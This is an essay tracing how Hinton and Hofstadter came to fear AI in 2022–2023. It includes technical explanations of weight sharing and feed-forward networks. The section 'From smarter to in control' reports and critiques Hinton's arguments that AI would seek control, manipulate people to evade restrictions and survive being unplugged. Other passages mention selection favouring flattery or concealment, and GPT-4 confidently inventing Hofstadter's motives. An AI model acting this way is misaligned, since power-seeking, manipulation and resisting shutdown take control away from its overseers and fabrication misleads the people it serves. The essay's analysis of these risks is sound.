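To explain the whale joke, a program has to recognize the two relevant meanings of one word and say why combining them is absurd. Copying an existing explanation wouldn't have worked. The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it’s great at analyzing them* (2022) quotes the researchers as saying that they wrote all the test jokes themselves, although the jokes "share abstract premises with existing jokes", such as wordplay. But the whale joke is a pun, and the internet is full of puns, a fair number of them with explanations. A skeptic could also object that Google chose which explanations to publish, and that a handful of good answers is little evidence of how often PaLM failed.

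Hinton's own test partly meets that objection. Probably in early 2023, he made up a joke and asked PaLM to explain it, and the reply made clear what was funny about it. He told Lazarus that PaLM's ability to do this "shocked" him. He could not remember the joke, so nobody can repeat the test. He had also assumed that software would have to become far more complicated, more like a brain, before it could reason this well, but PaLM, though large, was made by a simple method.

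ChatGPT's explanation of a later joke is better documented but less impressive. Fox News had asked Hinton for an interview, and he replied, "Fox News is an oxy moron." According to Rothman, ChatGPT first told Hinton that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. It found the second meaning, that Fox News is addictive like the drug OxyContin, only after Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", but he was still astonished. Rothman gives no date, but the interview request probably came after Hinton had begun to speak out. If so, the episode can't explain why he did.

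Hinton also had an answer for people who called these systems glorified autocomplete. To be really good at predicting the next word, he told Rothman, "you have to understand what's being said." The whale joke illustrates this fairly well, because PaLM had to keep track of both pods to predict a sensible explanation. It doesn't prove the general claim, since a program might predict well in many cases with a collection of shallower methods. The results of 2022 could not show how much of PaLM's success came from such methods.

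### Mortal computation

Hinton did not start warning people about AI when PaLM's results came out in April 2022. That December he gave a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, about how to make computers more like brains.

Digital computers waste a lot of energy on being exact. Google trained PaLM on 6,144 chips. If each drew about 170 watts, together they used about a megawatt, enough for some 35,000 human brains at the 30 watts that Hinton allows for one. An analog chip can use far less energy. It can multiply a signal by a weight by applying a voltage to a component whose conductance represents the weight, which produces a current equal to the product. It can then add the products by joining the wires. But no two analog components are quite the same, so weights that work on one chip will not work on the next.

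Hinton proposed accepting this and letting each chip learn to use its own quirks. Backpropagation, the usual training method, works out how each weight contributed to an error, which requires an accurate model of everything the network computes. Nobody has such a model of a messy analog chip. His paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* offered a substitute in which each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fake data, without needing to know exactly what the other layers do. TechTalks' *What is the “forward-forward” algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton’s new AI technique?* (2022) described the algorithm as still in early experimentation.

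He called the result "mortal computation", because everything the hardware has learned is lost when it dies. A new chip has to learn from scratch or imitate the old one. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), a paper by other researchers that builds on Hinton's method, says that nobody can copy such a program to millions of computers. Hinton thought the energy savings could justify this limitation. ArnoldIT's *Mortal Computation* (2022) quotes him as expecting "a completely different type of computer, not for a few years", which would exist alongside digital ones.

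A few months later the same comparison frightened him. He had treated the ability to copy a network as a convenience that engineers could give up, but he now thought it might be why digital networks would overtake brains. At an October 2023 panel recorded by CBMM (2023), a research center at MIT, he said he had been thinking about analog computation and energy that spring when he "suddenly realized" that digital systems, with their many identical copies, might be better than what people have. He described them as a form of intelligence that "couldn't evolve because it's so energy-intensive" and had needed people to create it. He called the idea radically new for him, because for 50 years he had believed that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better.

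### When he changed his mind

Accounts differ slightly on when Hinton changed his view. Metz wrote that it changed in 2022, as Google and OpenAI built systems using much more data. Time placed a "slow eureka moment" over the course of February 2023. At the CBMM panel, Hinton said the change came "this spring". Some press reports attributed it to GPT-4.

GPT-4 came out on 14 March, so if Time's date is right, it can only have confirmed a conclusion Hinton had already reached. The rest of the timeline is fairly consistent. In 2022 he saw from PaLM, and again when he tried his own joke, that language models could do something he had thought was a long way off. ChatGPT came out that winter, and he grew more uneasy the more he used it. Meanwhile, his work on analog chips had made him think hard about what digital ones can do that brains can't, and in or around February he connected this with what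 he had seen language models do. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* likewise names two turning points, the joke and the ease with which networks share what they learn.

Hinton gave all of these accounts after he had gone public, and people often remember such moments as neater than they were. But the analog work is on record from December 2022, before he had any new view to defend. It also helps explain why GPT-3 had not changed his mind in 2020. He needed both a better chatbot and an argument, and finding the argument did not require an experiment.

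### Copies that pool what they learn

The argument begins with a fact about digital hardware. If you copy a network's weights (its parameters) to a second computer, you get a second network that behaves identically. Now give N such copies different text to learn from. Each copy i works out its gradient gᵢ, a list with one number per weight, which says how the prediction error on its own text would change if that weight rose slightly. The copies then average their gradients,

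ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N,

and every copy makes the same small change to its weights w,

w_new = w − ηḡ,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose that one weight stands at 0.500 and three copies compute gradients of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 for it. The average is 0.1. With η = 0.01, all three copies move the weight to 0.499.

The copies are still identical, so they can repeat the process with new text. Because the gradient of an average error is the average of the gradients, the step is exactly the one a single network would have taken after reading all three texts. Each copy has therefore learned from text it never processed. Google used this method, called weight sharing, to train PaLM, with chips in two pods processing different data and combining the results. The whale joke that PaLM explained is therefore partly about how PaLM was trained.

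Two people cannot do this. Their brains have different numbers of neurons, connected in different ways, so the connections in one brain don't correspond to those in the other. A list of the changes in a violinist's brain after a lesson would be useless to anyone else. Hinton says that people have to use something like distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the outputs of another. This can be quite efficient between computers. For a photograph of a fox, the first network might give "fox" a probability of 0.85, "dog" 0.12 and "teapot" almost nothing. A second network that learns to match all these numbers also learns that foxes resemble dogs, whereas a child usually hears only the word "fox". Hinton describes education between people as "a slow and painful process" in LCFI's *Two Paths to Intelligence*, the announcement of a lecture he gave in Cambridge in May 2023.

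How much slower is it? Take a sentence of 100 characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the sentence carries roughly 100 bits. An update to PaLM contains one number for each of 540 billion weights. At 16 bits a number, that comes to

540,000,000,000 × 16 ≈ 8.6 trillion bits,

or as much as 86 billion sentences. Someone who spoke one sentence every five seconds, without sleeping, would need about 13,700 years to say them.

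These figures are correct but misleading, because they measure the size of the message, and most of the message is redundant. An update that a copy works out from a million tokens of text can't contain more new information than the text did. A million tokens is about four million characters, so the update can contain at most about four million bits, or 40,000 sentences. That is still a lot to learn in one step, but it is about two million times less than the first calculation suggests.

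Language can also convey more than the comparison suggests. A short message can have a large effect when the listener already has most of the knowledge needed to use it. "Wash your hands between patients" takes a few seconds to say, and it has saved many lives because the doctors who hear it already know what hands and patients are.

The part of the argument that still holds is that copies of a network can divide the work of learning. A thousand copies can each process a different book and pool the results, so that no book has to be processed twice, whereas a thousand people who had each read a different book would all have to read the other 999 to know them all well. Hinton's example for Lazarus was a doctor who has seen 100 million patients, including dozens with a particular rare condition. No human doctor could see that many in a lifetime, or make up the difference by attending conferences.

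The digital side has limits too. Once the average gradient is accurate, adding more copies helps less and less. Hinton also told Lazarus that when one agent learns something, "all the others know it instantly", which was true of networks in training but not of the chatbots people were using in 2023. When a copy of ChatGPT picked up a fact in a conversation, its weights did not change, so the other copies could not learn the fact until developers collected the conversation and trained on it. The premise about copying therefore holds for training, where it matters most, but was only potentially true of deployed systems.

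### Knowledge per connection

Weight sharing explains how a digital system could learn from more data than any person. Hinton also thought that such a system might learn better from the data it gets. In an October 2023 exchange reproduced by Digital Scholarship, he told *60 Minutes* that the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, while the human brain has about 100 trillion. Yet the chatbot "knows far more than you do", which suggested to him that it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections."

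This is the weakest step in the argument. It treats a weight, a single number, as equivalent to a synapse, a complicated living junction between cells. It also counts only the sort of knowledge that people write down. A brain uses many of its connections to see, walk, catch a ball and keep the body running, which a quiz doesn't test. A chatbot can answer far more questions about law and chemistry than almost anyone, and that needs explaining. But if someone knows no law because they never studied it, that isn't evidence that the brain stores knowledge poorly.

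The brain and a language model may also be solving different problems. Seventy years is about 2.2 billion seconds, so a brain with 100 trillion connections has roughly 45,000 of them for every second of its life. With so many connections and so little experience, it benefits from learning as much as possible from each experience. A language model has relatively few weights to hold a vast amount of text, so training forces it to compress. The fact that each is good at its own problem doesn't show which has the better learning method overall.

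The natural objection to Hinton's view that digital learning is superior is that people learn from far less data. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, or roughly 585 billion words. A student who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for twenty years takes in about 220 million, roughly 2,700 times fewer.

Hinton took this up at the CBMM panel, chaired by Tomaso Poggio, whom Google's captioning network had surprised in 2014. Hinton said people had been wrong to compare an MIT undergraduate, who has years of accumulated knowledge, with a network that starts from nothing. If you give the undergraduate and a trained language model the same new task and a few examples, "there's not nearly so much difference". In his view, people learn quickly because they bring rich expectations to whatever they are learning, and digital systems can have such expectations too.

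PaLM's results give him some support. It explained the whale joke after seeing two examples. Shown eight worked problems, it solved 58% of a set of grade-school math questions, close to the 60% that Narang and Chowdhery give as the average for children aged nine to twelve. The previous best system had needed 7,500 training problems and a calculator to reach 55%.

But his reply answers only part of the objection. A trained model may pick up a new task as fast as a student, but it took hundreds of billions of words to train, while the student needed only millions to reach the same starting point. Evolution presumably accounts for some of the difference, though nobody can say how much. Hinton can fairly say that the extra data may not matter much in practice. Where text is plentiful, a system that needs 2,700 times more of it will still learn sooner if it can spread the reading over thousands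 of chips. The objection is stronger where data is scarce. Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher on the same panel, said that a machine must run experiments to understand causes, and that none yet came close to "a lousy biologist" at designing one.

Hinton therefore made a good case that digital intelligence would overtake people, but his case that it was already a better kind of intelligence was not conclusive. He seems to have known that the second case was weaker. At the panel he said digital systems were "probably just a better form of intelligence", and Time quotes him as saying that they "may be" better than the brain. Yann LeCun thought the same systems lacked most of what intelligence requires.

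### From smarter to in control

The whale joke and the arithmetic of gradients don't explain why a smarter machine would take over, since it could outthink everyone alive and still do whatever it was told. Hinton gave two separate arguments for why it would take over.

One is about subgoals. An AI agent asked to get you to a wedding in Lisbon will be of little use unless it can set itself intermediate goals, such as finding a flight and paying for it. Hinton expects people to give systems this ability because it makes them efficient. But the agent could book the flight more reliably, and do nearly every other task better, if it had more money, more computers or more people who will do as it asks. "There's a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control," he told Rothman. He gave Lazarus the example of a baby in a highchair who drops a spoon, watches his mother pick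 it up, and drops it again. Hinton thinks the baby is trying to get control of her.

An AI might be able to gain control without force. Hinton suggested on CNN that an AI could get around its restrictions by "manipulating people to do what it wants", having learned from people how to manipulate (quoted in Smithsonian magazine). In a BBC interview, he called chatbots beginning to seek power a "nightmare scenario" (Taylor, 2023), so he did not present it as the outcome he most expected.

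The other argument is about evolution. If there are several highly intelligent systems and one starts making many copies of itself, it will come to outnumber the rest, just as a more infectious variant of a virus replaces the others. Being nice to people might not help it make copies. The ease of copying matters here too, and switching off one computer destroys nothing if the weights are stored on another. When Lazarus asked whether people could simply unplug a dangerous AI, Hinton smiled and answered with a line adapted from HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

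The subgoal argument shows that control would be useful to a system with almost any goal, but not that the system would pursue it. A chess program tries to dominate the board but never tries to stop its opponent from leaving the room, because its plans don't include the room. The danger therefore depends on how much of the world a system takes into account when it plans, and on whether training can keep it from pursuing some options. On the second point, Hinton said that the research problem is how to prevent these systems "from ever wanting to take control", and that nobody knew the answer.

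The evolutionary argument is more speculative. In 2023 companies decided which models to copy, and they made the most copies of the ones customers found useful. As long as people make that choice, selection should favor systems that please them. This may produce flattery or concealment rather than real obedience. Those are problems too, but Hinton described a contest between machines that copy themselves. That contest could begin only after people had lost control of the copying, so it can't explain how they would lose it.

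Hinton could have made both arguments in 2015, and his remark about the child and his parents was a rough version of their conclusion. He had more reason to spell them out in 2023.

### Leaving Google

Hinton gave Google notice in April 2023 and spoke by phone with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of its parent company, on Thursday 27 April. Metz's story appeared the following Monday. In the preceding weeks, more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing new systems, and 19 current and former leaders of the main professional association for AI had published a separate warning. Hinton signed neither, and told Metz that he had not wanted to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he had quit.

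Some readers thought the story meant he had left to attack Google. He corrected this the same day, writing that the company had "acted very responsibly". He gave Lazarus three reasons for leaving. He was 75 and found it harder to remember the fine details that technical work requires. He wanted to praise Google's record, and thought people would believe him more readily if he no longer worked there. He was also aware that he censored himself, which he thought anyone who works for an organization inevitably does. According to Time, Google had offered him a policy role, but he said he had never been very good at policy or interested in it.

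He was less consistent about regret. Metz reported that a part of him now regretted his life's work. Within days he told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets," because the decision to do the work had been wise at the time, even if it might turn out to be unfortunate. He did not call for the work to stop. He thought there was no chance of a pause, since China would not join one, and he expected AI to do a great deal of good in medicine. But he did tell Metz that companies should not scale the systems up further until they understood whether they could control them, which would seem to require some kind of pause.

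Other critics of Google thought Hinton had spoken up late. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, had left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later it fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, had helped organize protests at Google when she worked there. She said in May 2023 that it was disappointing to hear this from Hinton now, when he had not supported Gebru, Mitchell and others who took real risks much earlier in their careers.

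When CNN put the criticism to Hinton, he replied that their concerns were rather different from his, and less existentially serious than machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He also said that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company.

Hinton had cared about how his work was used. In the 1980s he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, and he had long opposed what he calls "robot soldiers". But Whittaker had asked about his conduct, and he replied by comparing the size of two dangers. A person can think that extinction matters more than biased software and still stand up for a colleague who loses her job over the software. Hinton's account of his own self-censorship supports Whittaker, because if it's easier to speak after leaving, those who spoke while they still had something to lose deserve more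 credit.

The dispute was also about what language models are. Gebru's paper compared them to parrots that string words together without reference to meaning. Someone who believes that will naturally worry about the people the systems mislead or replace, and see talk of a takeover as a distraction. Marx (2024), in *Geoffrey Hinton's misguided views on AI*, similarly called Hinton's outlook "very unhelpful" for dealing with harms such as those to workers. Hinton did mention lost jobs and a flood of fake pictures and text in nearly every interview he gave that May, but he ranked them below a takeover because he had come to believe that the systems understood what they were saying.

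## Hofstadter, 2022 to 2023

In June 2022, two months after Google published PaLM's explanation of the whale joke, Hofstadter was still arguing that language models had nothing behind their words. He made this argument in The Economist, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. A year later he told a podcast audience that he thought about the eclipse of humanity "practically all the time". The systems had improved by then, and he had also begun to treat their mistakes differently.

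### The nonsense questions

Hofstadter opened the essay with a list of things he had never expected, or wished, to see in his lifetime, including cars that drove themselves through complicated traffic and networks that predicted protein folding better than human experts. He also wrote that networks could translate "complex, highly idiomatic passages in a split second". This was a large concession, because four years earlier he had mocked Google Translate's handling of a passage about a couple's towels. Insightful people, some of them cognitive scientists, had been telling him that artificial consciousness was close. He did not agree, although he had always said that minds emerge from trillions of tiny computations.

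His evidence was GPT-3's responses to questions with no sensible answer, which he and a colleague, David Bender, had made up. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. It gave October 2016 as the date when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. It also answered that President Obama did not have a prime number of friends "because he is not a prime number."

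Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. Nobody has written about moving bridges across Egypt, so in his view the system had no text to draw on and started babbling. Anyone with a concept of bridges and Egypt would have noticed that the question made no sense. He concluded that there were "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes", only a huge amount of absorbed text. He thought most users missed this because they asked questions that published text already answers.

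Hofstadter had tried to make the program Copycat stretch its concepts. The nonsense questions tested whether GPT-3 could tell when someone had stretched a concept too far. The test was reasonable, but he did not say which version of GPT-3 he used, what text came before the questions, or how many questions it handled well.

### One extra sentence in the prompt

The missing details matter because GPT-3 continues text. On most web pages that list questions and answers, the questions make sense and an answer follows each one, so an answer is the most likely text to follow a question. Once a page contains one deadpan reply about walking across the Channel, another becomes even more likely. A student who suspects that an exam question is muddled may still answer it, assuming the teacher wants an answer. Similarly, GPT-3 could have produced all these answers even if it had some grasp of what bridges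 are.

An online critic soon tested this by starting with an instruction. GPT-3 was to answer questions about things that had actually happened, and reply "yo be real" to nonsense. The critic tossed a coin to decide whether each question would be real or absurd, and published the complete output of the only attempt. GPT-3 told the two apart. (One of Hofstadter's questions is also less absurd than he intended, since a Sudanese refugee walked nearly the whole length of the Channel Tunnel in 2015.)

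Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, was not persuaded. He suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. He allowed three replies (an answer, "I don't know" and "yo be real"), gave an example of each, and asked about 25 questions, many of them odd but meaningful. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. But it correctly replied "I don't know" when asked for the name of the prophet Amos's mother, and "yo be real" when asked for the name of his pet lobster. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance on a very small sample, but was not reliable.

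Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute who had worked with Hinton on neural networks in the 1980s, made a cleaner comparison in the slides for his talk *Brains and AI*, which show GPT-3's answers to the same questions under two prompts. Told only that it was a highly intelligent question-answering bot, GPT-3 gave a Channel record of 10 hours and 33 minutes and dated the bridge's second trip to 1978. Sejnowski then added one sentence telling it to reply "Nonsense" to questions that are nonsense. It rejected both questions and still correctly answered where the 1992 Olympics took place. Its invented figures differ from the ones Hofstadter got, which supports Hofstadter's view that GPT-3 was making them up on the spot.

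Sejnowski suggests that language models "mirror the intelligence of the interviewer", a subject he also discussed in a 2023 paper on what he calls the reverse Turing test. His contrasting example comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had invited Hofstadter to Google in 2014. Agüera y Arcas described to LaMDA, a Google language model, a playground scene in which Lucy gives Mateo a dandelion with a quick glance at Ramesh, and Mateo squashes it in his fist. LaMDA replied that Lucy might feel slighted. When he asked what would be in Mateo's hand, it described a crushed yellow flower, although he had not mentioned the color. If Sejnowski is right, Hofstadter got silly answers partly because he asked silly questions, and Agüera y Arcas deserves some of the credit for LaMDA's good answers.

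There is a better defense of Hofstadter than Davis's, which is that the warning makes the task much easier. Suppose that one question in 10,000 in ordinary text is nonsense, so the odds against any given question being nonsense are 9,999 to 1. To become 80% sure that a question is nonsense, which is odds of 4 to 1 in favor, a reader needs evidence that multiplies the odds by

4 × 9,999 ≈ 40,000.

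Now suppose the prompt leads the reader to expect nonsense a third of the time. The odds start at 2 to 1 against, and the evidence need only multiply them by

4 × 2 = 8.

These numbers are invented, but the gap between them is realistic. A crude cue, such as how seldom "transported" and "Egypt" occur together in the way Hofstadter used them, might supply a factor of 8. Someone who knows roughly how big Egypt is can easily supply a factor of 40,000. Hofstadter's unannounced questions were therefore the harder test of understanding, and GPT-3 failed it.

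Still, this defense holds only if GPT-3 was trying to judge whether the questions made sense and failed. A model that had recognized the absurdity might have predicted a deadpan answer anyway, because people who write such questions often answer them that way. So the essay's examples do not establish that GPT-3 had no concepts, though given how it did on Davis's clarinet question, neither do the replies establish that it had good ones.

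Later models did not need the warning. Users reported that ChatGPT, released that November, handled the questions without it, and the forum post *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* reports a test of some of them on GPT-4, which got them right. GPT-4 had probably not memorized the replies to Hofstadter, since most of its training text dates from before September 2021. It may have had better concepts than GPT-3, or it may have had similar ones and used them more, because OpenAI had trained it on people's judgments of its answers, and few people would approve of an invented date for moving a bridge. A handful of successes isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. But Hofstadter had taken the failure to notice nonsense as evidence that the models lacked concepts, and within a year that evidence had largely gone.

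He had also guessed wrong about what a system would need in order to "recognise absurd inputs for what they are". His essay allowed that a system might eventually do this if it combined language with sight, hearing and physical action in the world, but GPT-4 could do it after learning mainly from text.

Hofstadter thought that consciousness would require more than flexible concepts. A system would also have to know its own habits, strengths and weaknesses as well as people know theirs, which was his old idea of the strange loop. He put this "at least decades away", but said that his record of predicting the future was not very impressive. He asked readers not to hold him to the estimate, because "the world is changing faster than I ever expected it to."

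### The June 2023 interview

A year later, he told Kim in their interview that he had since had "a very traumatic experience", in which some of his most basic beliefs about the world had started "collapsing". He had believed that computers were rigid and that making them fluid would take centuries. He traced the collapse through a series of results. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and later Go programs beat some of the best players in the world. Then systems kept improving at translation, at giving intelligible answers to difficult questions, and at "even writing poetry".

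Deep Blue's win is an odd item on this list. It was 26 years old, and Hofstadter had long since explained it away by deciding that chess needed less thought than people believed. Perhaps he included it because that explanation gets weaker each time someone uses it. If a machine masters one task that seemed to require thought, the task may have been more mechanical than it looked. If machines go on to master Go, translation, conversation and some kinds of verse, it seems less likely that all these tasks were mechanical and more likely that the machines are doing something like thinking. He did not say that any program had written the witty verse novel he had named in 2018 as his cue to bow out. The list as a whole had shifted his view before that happened, and he stressed how fast the later items had come.

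He also gave Kim an argument for attributing meaning to what language models write, which contradicts what he had written about Google Translate. In the mid-1960s he had written a program that produced random grammatical sentences, and had wondered what made his own sentences different. He decided that his words had meaning because they tracked things in the world, whereas the program chose its words at random. He said today's systems were doing well by this standard, since much of what they produced was coherent and sensible, so he had to start assigning meaning to the symbols they used. He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knew where on it we are.

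Some of these steps are easier to accept than others. Consistent tracking alone doesn't show that a system has ideas, since a thermometer tracks the temperature consistently for years and nobody thinks it has any. A language model also combines its symbols in new ways to answer new questions, and this ability does support the claim about ideas. The last step reflects a change in Hofstadter's theory as well as his evidence. In The Economist he had said that a system with flexible concepts still wouldn't be conscious unless it knew itself well, but he now said that thinking brought some consciousness with it. He may have meant a much lower degree of consciousness, but in 2022 he had doubted that GPT-3 had any.

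He still found mistakes. He told Kim about a supposed proof by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3n + 1, where n is a whole number, is odd. When n is 1, the number is 4. In 2022 he would have taken this as a sign of hollowness beneath the surface. Now he mentioned it in passing and said that such nonsense was "being reduced over time". This seems the more sensible way to treat errors in a technology that is improving quickly, since a mistake by the current system is only weak evidence about the next one.

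Hofstadter was less certain about when machines would overtake people than the numbers people quote suggest. Part of him said five years, part said twenty, and another part said, "I don't know. I have no idea." He had no method for estimating the date, only the experience of having been caught off guard. His figures for the machines' speed were also loose. He guessed that they were a billion times faster than he was, but in his own example a system did an hour of his work in one second, which is 3,600 times faster.

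Hofstadter said it wasn't clear whether the systems would destroy humanity, but that it was "certainly conceivable". He said more about what would happen if they didn't. People would be left as a very small phenomenon beside something far more intelligent, which would be as incomprehensible to them as they are to cockroaches. He had described a similar fear of becoming "relics" to Google's engineers in 2014, but he now expected this to happen much sooner. He also said he felt diminished and "extremely inferior", because people constantly forget things, confuse things and contradict themselves, and that it almost felt as if humanity deserved to be eclipsed.

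Press reports left out some of this. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) described him as a prominent new member of the "AI doomers" and reported that he felt humanity would soon be "rightfully obsolete". He had told Kim that he didn't want to say people deserved to be eclipsed, though he then came close to saying it.

### Thought in a one-way network

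Hofstadter told Kim that language models are all "feed forward", meaning that signals pass through the network in only one direction, and that he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of such a design. "That doesn't make sense to me," he said, adding that this just showed he was naive.

Hofstadter's surprise follows from his theory, which explains the self entirely in terms of loops. Brains are full of connections that run backwards, but the network behind GPT-3 has none. Each of its 96 layers of artificial neurons transforms the results of the layer below and passes them up. By his theory, a network without loops should not be able to do much that resembles thought.

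Several readers of the interview pointed out that there is a loop, though it lies outside the network. When a model writes, the network processes the text so far, x₁, x₂, …, x_t, and computes the probability of each possible next token,

P(x_{t+1} | x₁, x₂, …, x_t).

The program then adds the token it picks to the text, so the output of each pass becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose someone asks for 17 × 24. The model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, then that 17 × 4 is 68. Once both numbers are in the text, the next pass only has to add them to get 408. A single pass can run at most 96 layers in sequence, but an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes, or 19,200 layers.

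The loop is also narrow. GPT-3 chooses among roughly 50,000 tokens, so each choice carries at most

log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits,

a tiny fraction of what the network has computed by the time it reaches the top layer. This understates what one pass can use from earlier ones, because while processing a new token, each layer can also consult what the layer below computed for the earlier tokens. But those results still only move upwards. The only thing that travels from the top of the network back to the bottom is the chosen token. It is a little like working out a problem by writing a word, rereading the page and writing another word.

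Asking a model to begin with "yes" or "no" and explain afterwards is therefore a bad way to get a considered answer, because the model has to answer before it has written any of the reasoning it could have used. Developers later trained models to write long passages of reasoning before they answer, which makes much fuller use of the loop.

This reply explains how a feed-forward network can work through a problem in many steps, but it doesn't show that the network has a self. A thermostat is also part of a loop, since the heating it switches on changes the temperature it measures. Hofstadter's strange loop requires a system that represents its own activity and acts on that representation. A chatbot that writes "I made an error above" and then corrects it does something of this kind, but it's hard to tell from the text whether the sentence reflects real knowledge of the chatbot's workings or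 only the way people write when they correct themselves.

The loop also does not account for everything that surprised him, since a model can often answer a difficult question in a single word, which takes only one pass. Hofstadter concluded, as he had dreaded since he heard EMI's mazurka, that the human mind might be less mysterious and less "impenetrably complex" than he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. But a simple design can produce a complicated system. People can describe GPT-3's layers in a few pages, yet nobody fully understands the 175 billion parameters that training produced. The success of language models suggests that engineers can get a thinking system, or something like one, without designing its complexity by hand, but it does not follow that the system or the mind it resembles is simple.

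### A travesty in his own voice

Hofstadter's journalism that summer gave little hint of any of this. On 22 June, a week before the interview appeared online, The Atlantic published *Generative AI Should Not Replace Thinking at My University*, his response to an email from Indiana University headed "Experiment with AI". He was horrified to find that "Experiment" was an order. The university was encouraging its staff to use chatbots to draft syllabuses, emails and reviews. He called chatbots a "grave menace to our entire culture and society", but also said they were constantly producing "bizarre, if not crazy, word salads". Friends had sent him two ChatGPT proofs of Fermat's last theorem containing middle-school-level errors. As far as he could tell, the systems had not understood anything they had taken in "in the way that an intelligent human being would".

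The Atlantic published a second essay by Hofstadter, *Gödel, Escher, Bach, and AI*, on 8 July 2023. A reader, Sami Al-Suwailem, had wanted to put the story of how Hofstadter wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (GEB) on a website. To save Hofstadter the trouble of telling it, Al-Suwailem asked GPT-4 to write a one-page essay called "Why Did I Write GEB?", based on the book's twentieth-anniversary edition, and sent it to Hofstadter for approval.

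GPT-4 wrote the essay in the first person, as Hofstadter, using phrases such as "passion for uncovering hidden connections" and "intricate tapestry of ideas". Hofstadter called it "a travesty from top to bottom". He had been driven by a desire to explain what an "I" is, and had never had any such passion. GPT-4 left out many particulars of the true story, such as the book on Gödel that captivated him at 14, the 32-page letter to a friend, and a dialogue he headed "FUGUE" on a whim, which gave him the idea of bringing in Bach. His father then suggested adding pictures, and he realized that he had been seeing Escher's prints in his mind all along. GPT-4 also left out the jokes and barely mentioned the dialogues between Achilles and the Tortoise.

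He told Al-Suwailem that he found language models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakery. He wrote that they rehashed words and phrases from their training rather than thinking up original ideas. If people came to accept them as reliable authorities on the world, when they had no experience of it outside text, this would "undermine the very nature of truth" on which society depends.

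Hofstadter had good reason to object to an essay that attributed invented motives to him, but as evidence of what GPT-4 could do, the essay has the same weakness as the nonsense questions. GPT-4 began its reply by apologizing that it could not access specific books, so it did not have the preface in which he tells the real story. A human ghostwriter who had not read the preface would not have known about the 32-page letter either, and would probably have written generalities. Al-Suwailem could have pasted the preface into the prompt. But an honest ghostwriter would have stopped after the apology, while GPT-4 confidently wrote a page of false autobiography, which is the behavior Hofstadter was complaining about.

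The essays and the interview are hard to reconcile completely. Both describe the technology as a menace, and the two dangers they describe are compatible. Fakery does harm while the machines are convincing but often wrong, and machines would eclipse people when they are usually right, so someone could sensibly fear fakery now and eclipse in ten years. Hofstadter told Kim that the systems still made too many mistakes for him to call them more intelligent than people, so he could call a particular text vapid without giving up his forecast.

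He was less consistent about whether the systems think. In the interview he said he had to credit them with meaning, and therefore with ideas and thinking. In July he said they rehashed what others had written. These statements can be reconciled, because he denied that the systems had *original* ideas and that they understood *in the way* an intelligent person does, which leaves room for some other way. But nothing in the essays suggests he had come to believe the systems think at all. A simple change of mind in either direction can't explain the difference, because the essays appeared both before and after the interview.

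Hofstadter was probably of two minds, and what he said depended on the occasion. In the essays he was defending human writing against people who were eager to hand it over to machines, and dwelling on the machines' abilities would have weakened his case. Kim, on the other hand, asked him what terrified him. He had shown the same division earlier, telling Google's engineers of his terror in 2014 and writing about the shallowness of Google Translate in 2018. By 2023, however, he had weaker grounds for his public doubts. In 2018 he had complained that a program could not keep track of who owned which car, and now he was complaining about clichés and a lack of humor.

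### Brooks, Hinton and borrowed alarm

In 2023, the New York Times columnist David Brooks came across the 2018 translation essay, and it made him happy. Brooks (2023) wrote in *Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed*, published on 13 July, that he had become an AI "limitationist", someone who thinks that AI will be an amazing tool but no match for human intelligence, and a scientist he greatly admired was arguing the same thing. When Brooks later saw in a newsletter headline that Hofstadter had changed his mind, he listened to the podcast and telephoned him.

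Hofstadter confirmed to Brooks what he had told Kim. He said that ChatGPT could do things he had never expected of it, and that he felt jittery nearly all the time. He also gave Brooks a more specific reason than he had given Kim. He had long argued that intelligence is the ability to find the essence of a complex situation, which people mostly do by analogy. In Brooks's example, a man hears that you haven't read his column and says he never wanted you to read it. You immediately think of sour grapes and ignore everything else about the conversation. Hofstadter said that AI could not do this reliably two years earlier, but now did it all the time. He asked how anyone could say that AI wasn't thinking if it did this in ways that made sense.

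This matters more than the list of results in the interview, because analogy was the center of Hofstadter's theory. He could concede chess to machines without giving up much of that theory. But if a machine could make analogies across everyday life, it had acquired the fluid concepts he had spent decades trying to build into Copycat. Brooks's column gives no example of an analogy that impressed Hofstadter, so readers had to take the observation on trust.

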